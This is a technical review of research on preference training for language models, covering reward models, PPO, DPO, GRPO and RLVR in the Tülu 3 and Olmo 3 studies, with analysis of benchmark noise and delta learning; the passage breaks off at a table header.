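- **Strength of the models that wrote the responses.** Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest, middle or weakest group of models gave 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The weakest group included models far behind GPT-4, yet its responses were just as useful for training.
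- **Amount.** Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 cost 1.1 points. The same cut cost 0.8 points for Nectar, which started with 180,099 pairs, and 0.3 for HH-RLHF, which started with 158,530.

The number of pairs in a dataset is a poor predictor of how well it will do. HelpSteer, the predecessor of Nvidia's HelpSteer2, scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs, while the larger, full HH-RLHF dataset scored 58.1.

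### Better reward models, similar policies

When Ivison and colleagues switched PPO from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback, they replaced both the reward model and the training prompts, and the average score rose by 6.3 points. In their ranking, they count this gain as an effect of data, but it is also evidence that the choice of reward model can matter a lot.

In a separate, narrower test of reward models, they started from the UltraFeedback reward model and tried making it larger, training it on a wider mix of data, or both. The mix combined UltraFeedback with five other datasets, for a total of about 260,000 pairs. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and by best-of-N selection, drawing 16 responses from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. They then used each reward model to train the 13B policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

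| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, wider mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, wider mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The wider mix raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse. This contradicts Meta's claim for Llama 2 that any gain in the reward model carries over directly to the chat model. Of the three improved reward models, only the 70B UltraFeedback model raised the policy's average, mostly through a 5-point gain in grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

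Best-of-N selection benefited much more than PPO did. The SFT model scored 46.0 on GSM8K. Using the 70B wider-mix reward model to choose the best of 16 SFT answers raised the score to 67.5, while training the policy on it with PPO raised the score only to 51.5. The reward model could evidently identify good answers, but PPO turned little of that ability into a better policy.

The 70B wider-mix reward model gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by about 5 points, although its overall average was below that of the original 13B model. A developer who measured only chat quality would have concluded that the 70B reward model was well worth using.

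Part of the mismatch may come from what RewardBench measures. The wider mix raised the 13B reward model's score on the safety pairs from 52.2, barely above chance, to 85.9, and on ordinary chat from 74.3 to 97.2. But the policy's safety score was already 91.8 after SFT and stayed there when Ivison and colleagues trained it with the weakest reward model, so a reward model that judged safety better had little room to raise it.

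Some details of the training also make small differences hard to interpret. The runs with 70B reward models used a lower KL penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, which worked better for the larger models. Ivison and colleagues also did not rescale the reward models' scores to a common range. Multiplying all scores by 2 has the same effect on the training objective as halving the KL penalty, so changing the reward model can also change how far the policy moves. They describe their results as robust to this. The same PPO set-up scored 62.2 in the main comparison but 61.7 in an appendix. That half-point difference is almost as large as the gain from the 70B reward model.

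The gain did recur in a second set of runs, with Llama 3 8B as the base model. The average score was 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO, 64.9 after PPO with an 8B reward model and 65.8 after PPO with a 70B one. In these runs, the larger reward model added about as much as the switch from DPO to PPO.

### Prompts and reward models together

Once it has a reward model, PPO needs only prompts, not labelled pairs, so a developer can choose prompts that target a particular skill. Ivison and colleagues tried this with 20,000 mathematics prompts from several sources. Training with prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46 after SFT to 62. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the policy did worse on any of the mathematics prompts than on UltraFeedback's. That reward model may have been inaccurate at scoring responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

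A larger reward model and new prompts therefore each affect how much the other helps. The main reward-model comparison used only UltraFeedback prompts, which the smaller reward model had already been trained on, so it may understate how much a stronger one can help.

When Ivison and colleagues mixed targeted mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback, keeping the total number of prompts the same, all four overall averages fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. In the Llama 3 runs, the mixed prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Drops that large suggest that something went wrong in training, though the paper says only that the mixed prompts did not help.

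### Why accuracy may not carry over

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

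Suppose a policy writes three equally likely responses to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both order the responses correctly, so both have perfect accuracy, and best-of-N selection would pick the same response with either. But reinforcement learning changes the policy according to how far each score is from the average, and the second model's scores are all so close to the average that the policy gets very little signal about what to change.

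Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In the example, the second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its bound is about 12 times longer. Rescaling all the scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a reward model can have a wide range of scores overall and still give nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy writes.

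They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and an existing reward model that stood in for human judgment as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on the true reward model's preferences, varying the share of prompts with on-policy pairs. A sixth was the true reward model with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. They rescaled all the reward models to a common range before comparing them.

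| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

Razin and colleagues trained the policy with a version of REINFORCE. The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues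 do not suggest that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. Ivison and colleagues trained for a single pass over the prompts, so a lack of variance could plausibly have mattered. They did not report the variance of their reward models, so this is only a possible explanation for their results.

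The table also shows that testing a reward model on other models' responses can mislead. Of the learned models in the table, the one trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but the least accurate on the policy's own. RewardBench also uses responses from other sources. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another.

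### Benchmark scores and training results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared benchmark scores with training results for many more reward models. In their test, a reward model must pick the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection.

The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model, which averaged 54.1 before PPO. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, so the benchmark was useful for identifying which ones to avoid. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on it produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 achieved by the Allen Institute's DPO version. Reward model accuracy seems to limit the policy only up to a point.

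Some high-scoring reward models gave clearly worse results. They had started from a different post-trained model than the policy, or had been trained on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

Neither mismatch explains the earlier result with the wider data mix. All four reward models that Ivison and colleagues tested started from Tülu 2 and had trained on UltraFeedback, which matched the policy's prompts. The levelling-off fits that result better. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because they come from the same institute, share several authors and use similar PPO settings. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) goes further and reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and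 the quality of the policies trained with them.

### When a separate reward model should help

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when training through a reward model should beat DPO. In the case of unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the answer depends on whether each model is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution:

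| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward model route at least as good | Either can win |

Training against a good reward model finds the best policy available when the policy is limited, while DPO may find a worse one because it fits preferences instead of maximising reward. But a poor reward model passes its errors to the policy, and DPO avoids them by learning directly from the preference pairs.

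A separate reward model also has an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which responses have $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the true reward. The reward model's error from $n$ comparisons shrinks like $k \log d / n$, and DPO's like $d/n$. The reward model can exploit the fact that few features matter, while DPO must learn how each token affects the reward of everything that may follow it, which mixes the simple reward with the complicated behaviour of the reference model. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, reward models also learned more than DPO did from small sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

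Shi and colleagues cite the Allen Institute's results with large reward models as support for their theory. In the matched runs, the policy and the reward model had the same size and learned from the same pairs. This setup is closest to the case in which the two routes tie with unlimited data, so a small advantage for PPO with limited data fits the theory. But the advantage should then be larger where data is scarcer, and the results don't clearly show that. PPO's advantage was 1.2 points with 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena, but it was also 1.2 points with 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback and only 0.1 with the same number from HH-RLHF.

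PPO's advantage may also come from its use of fresh responses. Meta's later experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is some evidence for this, since GRPO did no better than DPO when both used fresh responses.

### Evidence that better reward models do help

The main historical evidence on the other side is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where larger reward models led to higher scores from an artificial judge. The relationship was regular enough to predict the peak score from the reward model's size. Those scores measured exactly what the reward models had learned to estimate. An average over 11 benchmarks is a much less direct measure of what a reward model learns, and some of those benchmarks may barely depend on what the preference data rewards.

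Its results for the amount of data were less regular. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a rule for that case. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point, $\sigma$ the spread in true quality, and $p$ the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt, then the achievable gain is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

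The logarithm means returns diminish quickly, since each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data. The minimum means more data helps only if the policy is also allowed to move further from its starting point. A developer who improves the reward model but leaves a tight KL limit in place may see no benefit. This could partly explain why Ivison and colleagues got their best results from the 70B reward model with a lower KL penalty, though the rule describes the amount of data, not the size of the reward model.

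In the experiments, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training a policy. Accurate reward models help most reliably in best-of-N selection, so the same gains may not appear after PPO.

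An experiment on image generation did train the policy. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took a reward model at four points in its training on human votes and used each version to train FLUX.2-dev, a text-to-image model, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, then compared each trained model's images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts.

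| Human preference pairs seen by the reward model | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 0.642 |

This is close to the test needed to check Meta's claim about Llama 2, and the result supports the claim. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.015, so the rise from 0.537 to 0.642 is too large to be sampling error in the evaluation. The changes after 100,000 pairs are less certain. Ban and colleagues did each training run only once. They also reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts, which probably inflates all four figures somewhat.

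The benefit also depended on the rest of the reward. The recipe combined the preference score with checklists, in which another model answered questions such as whether the image contained everything in the prompt. When Ban and colleagues trained on the preference score alone, the win rate was only 0.507, even with the reward model trained on 5.6 million pairs. The preference score kept rising while the images got worse. With the checklists included, a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs produced a win rate of 0.537.

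## Tülu 3 and the size of random variation

Many of the differences Ivison and colleagues found between algorithms and reward models were about a point or less. Interpreting differences that small requires knowing how much scores vary by chance. The Allen Institute measured part of this variation for Tülu 3, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released in November 2024. It repeated the same SFT recipe with different random seeds, which determine chance choices such as the order of the training examples. The 8B model's average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, and the 70B model's from 70.0 to 72.6.

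### An open recipe

Lambert and colleagues wanted to beat Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1 and to let anyone repeat the result. Their recipe has three training stages, and they released the weights after each one, along with the training data and the code for training and evaluation.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Lambert and colleagues collected 939,344 prompts for the whole recipe, 57% from public sources and 43% synthetic. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses in the new synthetic SFT datasets, so this stage is partly distillation from stronger models.

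The second stage is DPO on pairs built from roughly 200,000 to 300,000 of the prompts. Several models, including Tülu 3's own SFT model, answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one.

The team used a length-normalized version of DPO, which divides each response's term by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

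$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In ordinary DPO the logarithm is a sum over tokens, so long responses contribute more. If the policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token response contributes 1 and a 500-token response contributes 5. After normalization by length, both contribute 0.01. These values are so small that $\beta$ has to be much larger, 5 instead of a typical 0.1.

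The third stage is RLVR with PPO on about 30,000 prompts: problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and instructions of the kind that IFEval checks.

### What each stage moved

The scores below come from the model card that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published for *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*. The average covers 12 benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 score is a win rate corrected for response length.

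| | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
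| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO produced nearly all of the rise after SFT. But much of that rise is on AlpacaEval 2, which accounts for 44% of the net gain at 8B and 58% at 70B. Excluding that benchmark, DPO raised the 70B model's average by only about 1.5 points. As with UltraFeedback, the model that labelled the preference pairs is closely related to the one that judges the benchmark, which may inflate the gain. This problem affects the large gains on MATH and TruthfulQA less. Safety scores fell by more than 5 points at both sizes.

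At 8B, RLVR's gains are mostly on the three skills it trained, with 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. The GSM8K gain is about 44 of 1,319 test problems and is probably real. The IFEval gain is about seven prompts and could easily be chance. Lambert and colleagues also describe surprising improvements on three benchmarks that RLVR didn't target, BigBenchHard (a reasoning test), DROP (reading comprehension) and AlpacaEval 2. On the 8B model these improvements were 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 points, and the average across all nine untargeted benchmarks fell slightly. At 70B, RLVR changed the overall average by 0.1 points.

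### How large a difference has to be

The ranges across seeds give a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. On average, three draws from a normal distribution span 1.69 standard deviations, and five draws span 2.33, so the 8B model's range of 0.3 points suggests a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18, and the 70B model's range of 2.6 suggests 1.1 to 1.5. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. If each recipe is run once, a difference of less than about half a point between two 8B recipes is therefore weak evidence that one is better, as is a difference of less than three or four points between two 70B recipes.

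Surprisingly, the larger model varied much more. One unlucky run could have produced the wide range, and a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is unreliable. Still, a developer comparing single 70B runs cannot assume that the noise is as small as at 8B.

The released 70B SFT model scores 72.6, the top of its range, because the team kept the best run. This affects how much credit the next stage, DPO, gets. If DPO would have reached 75.9 from any of the SFT runs, its gain would have been 5.9 points from the worst run instead of 3.3.

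Evaluation also adds noise. The 8B SFT model averages 60.1 in the institute's ablations but 60.4 on the model card. Only the MMLU score differs, at 62.1 in the ablations and 65.9 on the model card. Changing how one benchmark was run therefore moved the average as much as changing the seed did.

Repeating a whole pipeline can go worse than any of these figures suggest. The institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2, its own family of base models, and had to retrain the 13B version because of a faulty tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Huang (2025), who worked on the reinforcement learning, reported in posts that "running the exact recipe" gave worse models after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. More tuning helped, but scores on GSM8K and MATH remained low, so Huang ran two further rounds of RLVR to recover them. Repeating RLVR on the 7B model caused no such trouble. The tokenizer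 had changed, so this was not a pure test of chance, but it shows how much a good final score can depend on extra attempts that a recipe leaves out.

Some effects are far too large for seeds to explain. The team removed one kind of data at a time from the 8B SFT mix:

| Data removed | Average | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat (real users' chats with ChatGPT) | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 7.5 |
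| Synthetic prompts written for invented personas | 58.6 | IFEval from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K from 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | Safety from 93.1 to 74.7 |

Each removal lowered the average score by at least four times the seed range, and the score on the matching skill by much more. Each also made the dataset smaller, but a general shortage of data would not have lowered a different skill's score the most each time. This is some of the clearest evidence in these reports that data caused a particular gain.

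### Which preference data helped

The team ran a series of experiments on the 8B model to choose its preference data. They produced four main findings.

Performance after DPO rose as the Tülu 3 team added unique prompts. Until then, open developers had relied mostly on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts.

Adding more pairs per prompt helped less than adding new prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, which can form six pairs, and the Tülu 3 team used the extra pairs to expand the dataset from about 64,000 pairs to about 380,000. Meta had also favoured a wider range of prompts for Llama 2.

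**New prompts did slightly better than prompts reused from SFT.** This is the least certain finding, because the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

Preference pairs that included the SFT model's own (on-policy) responses gave a better average score than pairs written entirely by other models. Meta's later experiment with online DPO supports the same conclusion and found much larger effects, so Tülu 3 isn't the only evidence for it.

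The team also tried synthetic pairs aimed at single skills. The instruction-following pairs improved IFEval scores, but the mathematics and coding pairs didn't improve scores on their target benchmarks.

The average ranged from 60.54 to 62.27 across the 8B preference mixes. That spread of 1.7 points is nearly six times the range across SFT seeds. If ten mixes were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 0.18, the expected spread would be about 0.55 points. The best mix is therefore very probably better than the worst, but the order of mixes a few tenths of a point apart means little.

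This reasoning assumes that DPO is about as repeatable as SFT, which the seed runs did not test. With a standard deviation of 0.56, the scores of ten equally good mixes would typically span the full 1.7 points. Repeating one DPO run a few times would have shown how repeatable DPO is, with modest extra compute.

### Judges and algorithms

To choose an LLM judge, the team had five models label the same responses and trained a DPO model on each set of labels.

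| Judge | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

The gap between first and last is 0.7 points, barely above the half-point yardstick, and the top three are indistinguishable. The ranking is less reliable than the practical conclusion that a judge with downloadable weights worked about as well as GPT-4o. The team chose GPT-4o mainly for convenience and cost.

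Tülu 3 compared algorithms using UltraFeedback and an early SFT checkpoint. One of them was SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO that averages over tokens, uses no reference model, and trains for a minimum gap between the scores of the two responses.

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no preference training | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
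| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO scored highest, 1.8 points above PPO's best result, and was the only method that improved on the SFT checkpoint. But it had six attempts to PPO's two, and its scores varied by 10.5 points depending on the settings. With the same $\beta$ and learning rate, cutting training from three passes over the data to one raised its average from 53.4 to 57.3, a gain about twice as large as its lead over PPO.

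The number of passes also undermines the comparison with ordinary DPO, which ran for three passes. With three passes, length-normalized DPO scored between 46.8 and 56.1, so it beat ordinary DPO's 55.2 only with some settings. The experiment doesn't establish that dividing by length caused the improvement.

Lambert and colleagues list length-normalized DPO as better than PPO, DPO and SimPO, but they also say that results were "roughly similar" with better tuning, and that they chose DPO for simplicity and efficiency. The numbers fit the claim of similar results better. A few months earlier, Ivison and colleagues had found PPO slightly ahead on the same dataset with a different base model. Because the advantage changed direction between two studies at the same institute, it is unlikely to be a general property of either algorithm.

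### Reinforcement learning with and without a reward model

Tülu 3's RLVR stage takes its reward from automatic checks. In one experiment, the team added a learned reward model's score to the reward PPO received for a correct answer. This made the results noisier, particularly the average over all benchmarks, and the team dropped it. The final recipe used a reward model only to initialize PPO's value model.

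Training with these checks still required a KL penalty. When the team set the penalty low, the policy moved further from its starting point and earned more reward, but its average score fell. A policy can satisfy a checkable constraint, such as a word limit, and still answer the request badly.

Two methods that relied on a learned judge did not reliably help. The team tried online DPO for mathematics, using a reward model to rank new responses from the policy. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and MATH scores fell. The team also tried rejection sampling to improve the SFT data, but the gains were small for the computing required, and the available LLM judges had trouble picking the best of several responses. Results improved when the original response was among the candidates, which suggests that the new responses were often no better than the ones they replaced. Meta built six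 rounds of Llama 3 around rejection sampling, so the poor results here may be due more to the judges and prompts available to the team than to the method.

Skipping DPO gives better evidence for how to divide the credit. Lambert and colleagues report that RLVR produced larger gains when it started from the SFT model than from the DPO model, though the best final models came from doing DPO first. DPO and RLVR therefore supply some of the same improvement, and the shared part appears under DPO in the stage table because DPO comes first.

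The best prompts for RLVR also depended on model size. Ai2 reports in *tulu 3 405B* that training on MATH problems alone worked better than mixing in GSM8K and IFEval-style prompts for larger models, but not for smaller ones. The 70B model had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5 after DPO. The near-zero average gain at 70B may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as a limit of RLVR.

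### Tülu 3.1 and the switch to GRPO

In February 2025 the institute released Tülu 3.1 8B, which differs from Tülu 3 8B only in the final stage, where GRPO replaced PPO. Since GRPO has no value model, the recipe no longer uses a reward model.

| | After DPO | Tülu 3 (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
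| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| BigBenchHard | 65.8 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 81.2 |

GRPO gained 1.9 points on average and PPO gained 0.4, starting from the same DPO model and using the same prompts. Eleven of the 12 benchmarks improved on Tülu 3, including several that the training did not target. The exception was safety, which fell by another 4.3 points and has dropped at every stage since SFT.

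The overall gain is large enough to take seriously, but the algorithm was not the only change. The released GRPO checkpoint had trained on 1,474,560 responses (16 for each of 48 prompts at every step), almost 15 times the roughly 100,000 used for PPO. Ai2 also raised the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B* to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and mentions further tuning of other settings. It took the checkpoint from step 1,920 of a run configured for about 13,000 steps. If Ai2 chose that step by looking at the benchmark curves, the final scores also include some luck.

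Huang called the length of training a confounder and attributed part of the gain to it. Huang also ran PPO and GRPO on the MATH prompts alone with almost identical settings. PPO ended near Tülu 3's MATH score, and GRPO ended higher. This is the best available evidence that GRPO itself contributed, but it is one comparison on one skill, without repeated seeds. The algorithm and the additional training probably each account for part of the 1.5-point improvement over Tülu 3, but the proportions are unknown.

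### How much the starting model decides

The team also held the SFT data fixed and changed the base model. After the same SFT, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. The 17.9-point difference is more than twice the 8 points that Llama lost when the team removed all the mathematics data from its SFT mix.

This gap is also larger than the total gain from the later stages. DPO and the improved RLVR of Tülu 3.1 together brought Llama 3.1 8B to 47.8, still below Qwen's score after SFT alone. Even Llama 3.1 70B, with ten times as many parameters as Qwen 2.5 7B, scored only 53.7 at that point. A developer who switched from Llama to Qwen while changing the post-training recipe could easily credit the recipe with a gain that came from the base model.

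Post-training also affects the score. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 69.9 on MATH in the institute's tests, about 20 points higher than the same base model trained on Tülu 3's SFT data. Alibaba's version went through a complete post-training recipe and the other only through SFT, so the gap can't show which ingredient Tülu 3 lacked. It may also reflect how well each recipe suits Qwen's pretraining data.

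The value of a later stage also depends on the starting model. RLVR added 3.3 points on GSM8K to the 8B Llama model and nothing to the 70B one. Huang reports a gain of almost 10 points for OLMoE, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. An estimate of RLVR's contribution therefore applies only to models with similar room to improve.

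## Olmo 3 and preference training without a reward model

GPT-4o rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a family of fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute labeled responses by which model wrote them, without a reward model or LLM judge (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, December 2025). Two Alibaba models answered each of 200,000 prompts. The answer from Qwen3 32B became the chosen response, and the answer from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, became the rejected one.

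This method, delta learning, assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better and that the difference between the two answers (the delta) matters more for training than the quality of either one. The institute had a practical reason to try it, since few open models wrote out long reasoning and a judge would therefore have had little variety to rank. The stages are in the same order as for Tülu 3.

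### Training on the pairs or on the chosen responses alone

Ettinger and colleagues trained an SFT checkpoint of the 7B model further in two separate runs. One trained it to imitate the chosen responses in the preference pairs, and the other used DPO on the pairs. AIME 2025 contains competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
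|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Imitation lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered MMLU, BigBenchHard and IFEval. Its IFEval score was slightly below imitation's. The 8.4-point difference between the averages comes from adding the rejected responses and a loss that can use them.

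The reason imitation failed is less clear. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. But Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same tests, almost 13 points above the checkpoint, so its answers were not poor. The earlier SFT data came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, and the institute had checked many of those answers for correctness. The new responses were filtered less and came from a different mix of prompts, and either difference could have contributed.

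### Why a contrast can teach what imitation cannot

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, demonstrated the effect by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

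SFT trains a model to imitate the example, even if the model already does better. DPO moves the model in the direction from the worse of two examples to the better one, and can move it past the better one.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. The correct rule is a vector $\theta^*$ of length 1, and a model is more accurate the smaller its angle to $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, also of length 1, label the data, and the student learns to prefer the labels from $\theta_c$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of that movement that points toward the correct rule is proportional to

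$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the teachers' angles to $\theta^*$. The difference is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however bad both are. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, those errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so a small step does little harm.

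For example, suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, whereas imitating the better teacher would lower the student's accuracy toward 70%. But the largest possible gain for a typical pair in this setting is only about 0.2 percentage points, and too much training makes the student worse. The proof shows how such a pair can move the student in the right direction, but it doesn't explain why the gains in language models are so much larger.

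Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and 8B SFT checkpoint but replaced the preference pairs with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen) and 1.5B (rejected). Training on these pairs produced gains as large as those from judged data.

| Preference data | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's, rated by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen pairs, larger model's answer chosen | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

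The last three scores are too close to rank. GPT-4o agreed with the rule, which prefers the larger model's response, on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing the rule with GPT-4o's judgments brought no measurable benefit. Geng and colleagues estimated that rating Tülu 3's data had cost about $10,000.

Geng and colleagues found limits to this rule when they tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Larger differences in quality gave better results only up to about 0.55 points, as rated by GPT-4o on a five-point scale. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it had been after SFT. DPO had made both the preferred and the rejected responses less probable, which may be especially harmful when both are better than what the student writes.

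### Starting RLVR from two checkpoints

Most stage tables omit the score for RLVR without DPO. Ettinger and colleagues measured it by running 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B reasoning model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint.

| | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
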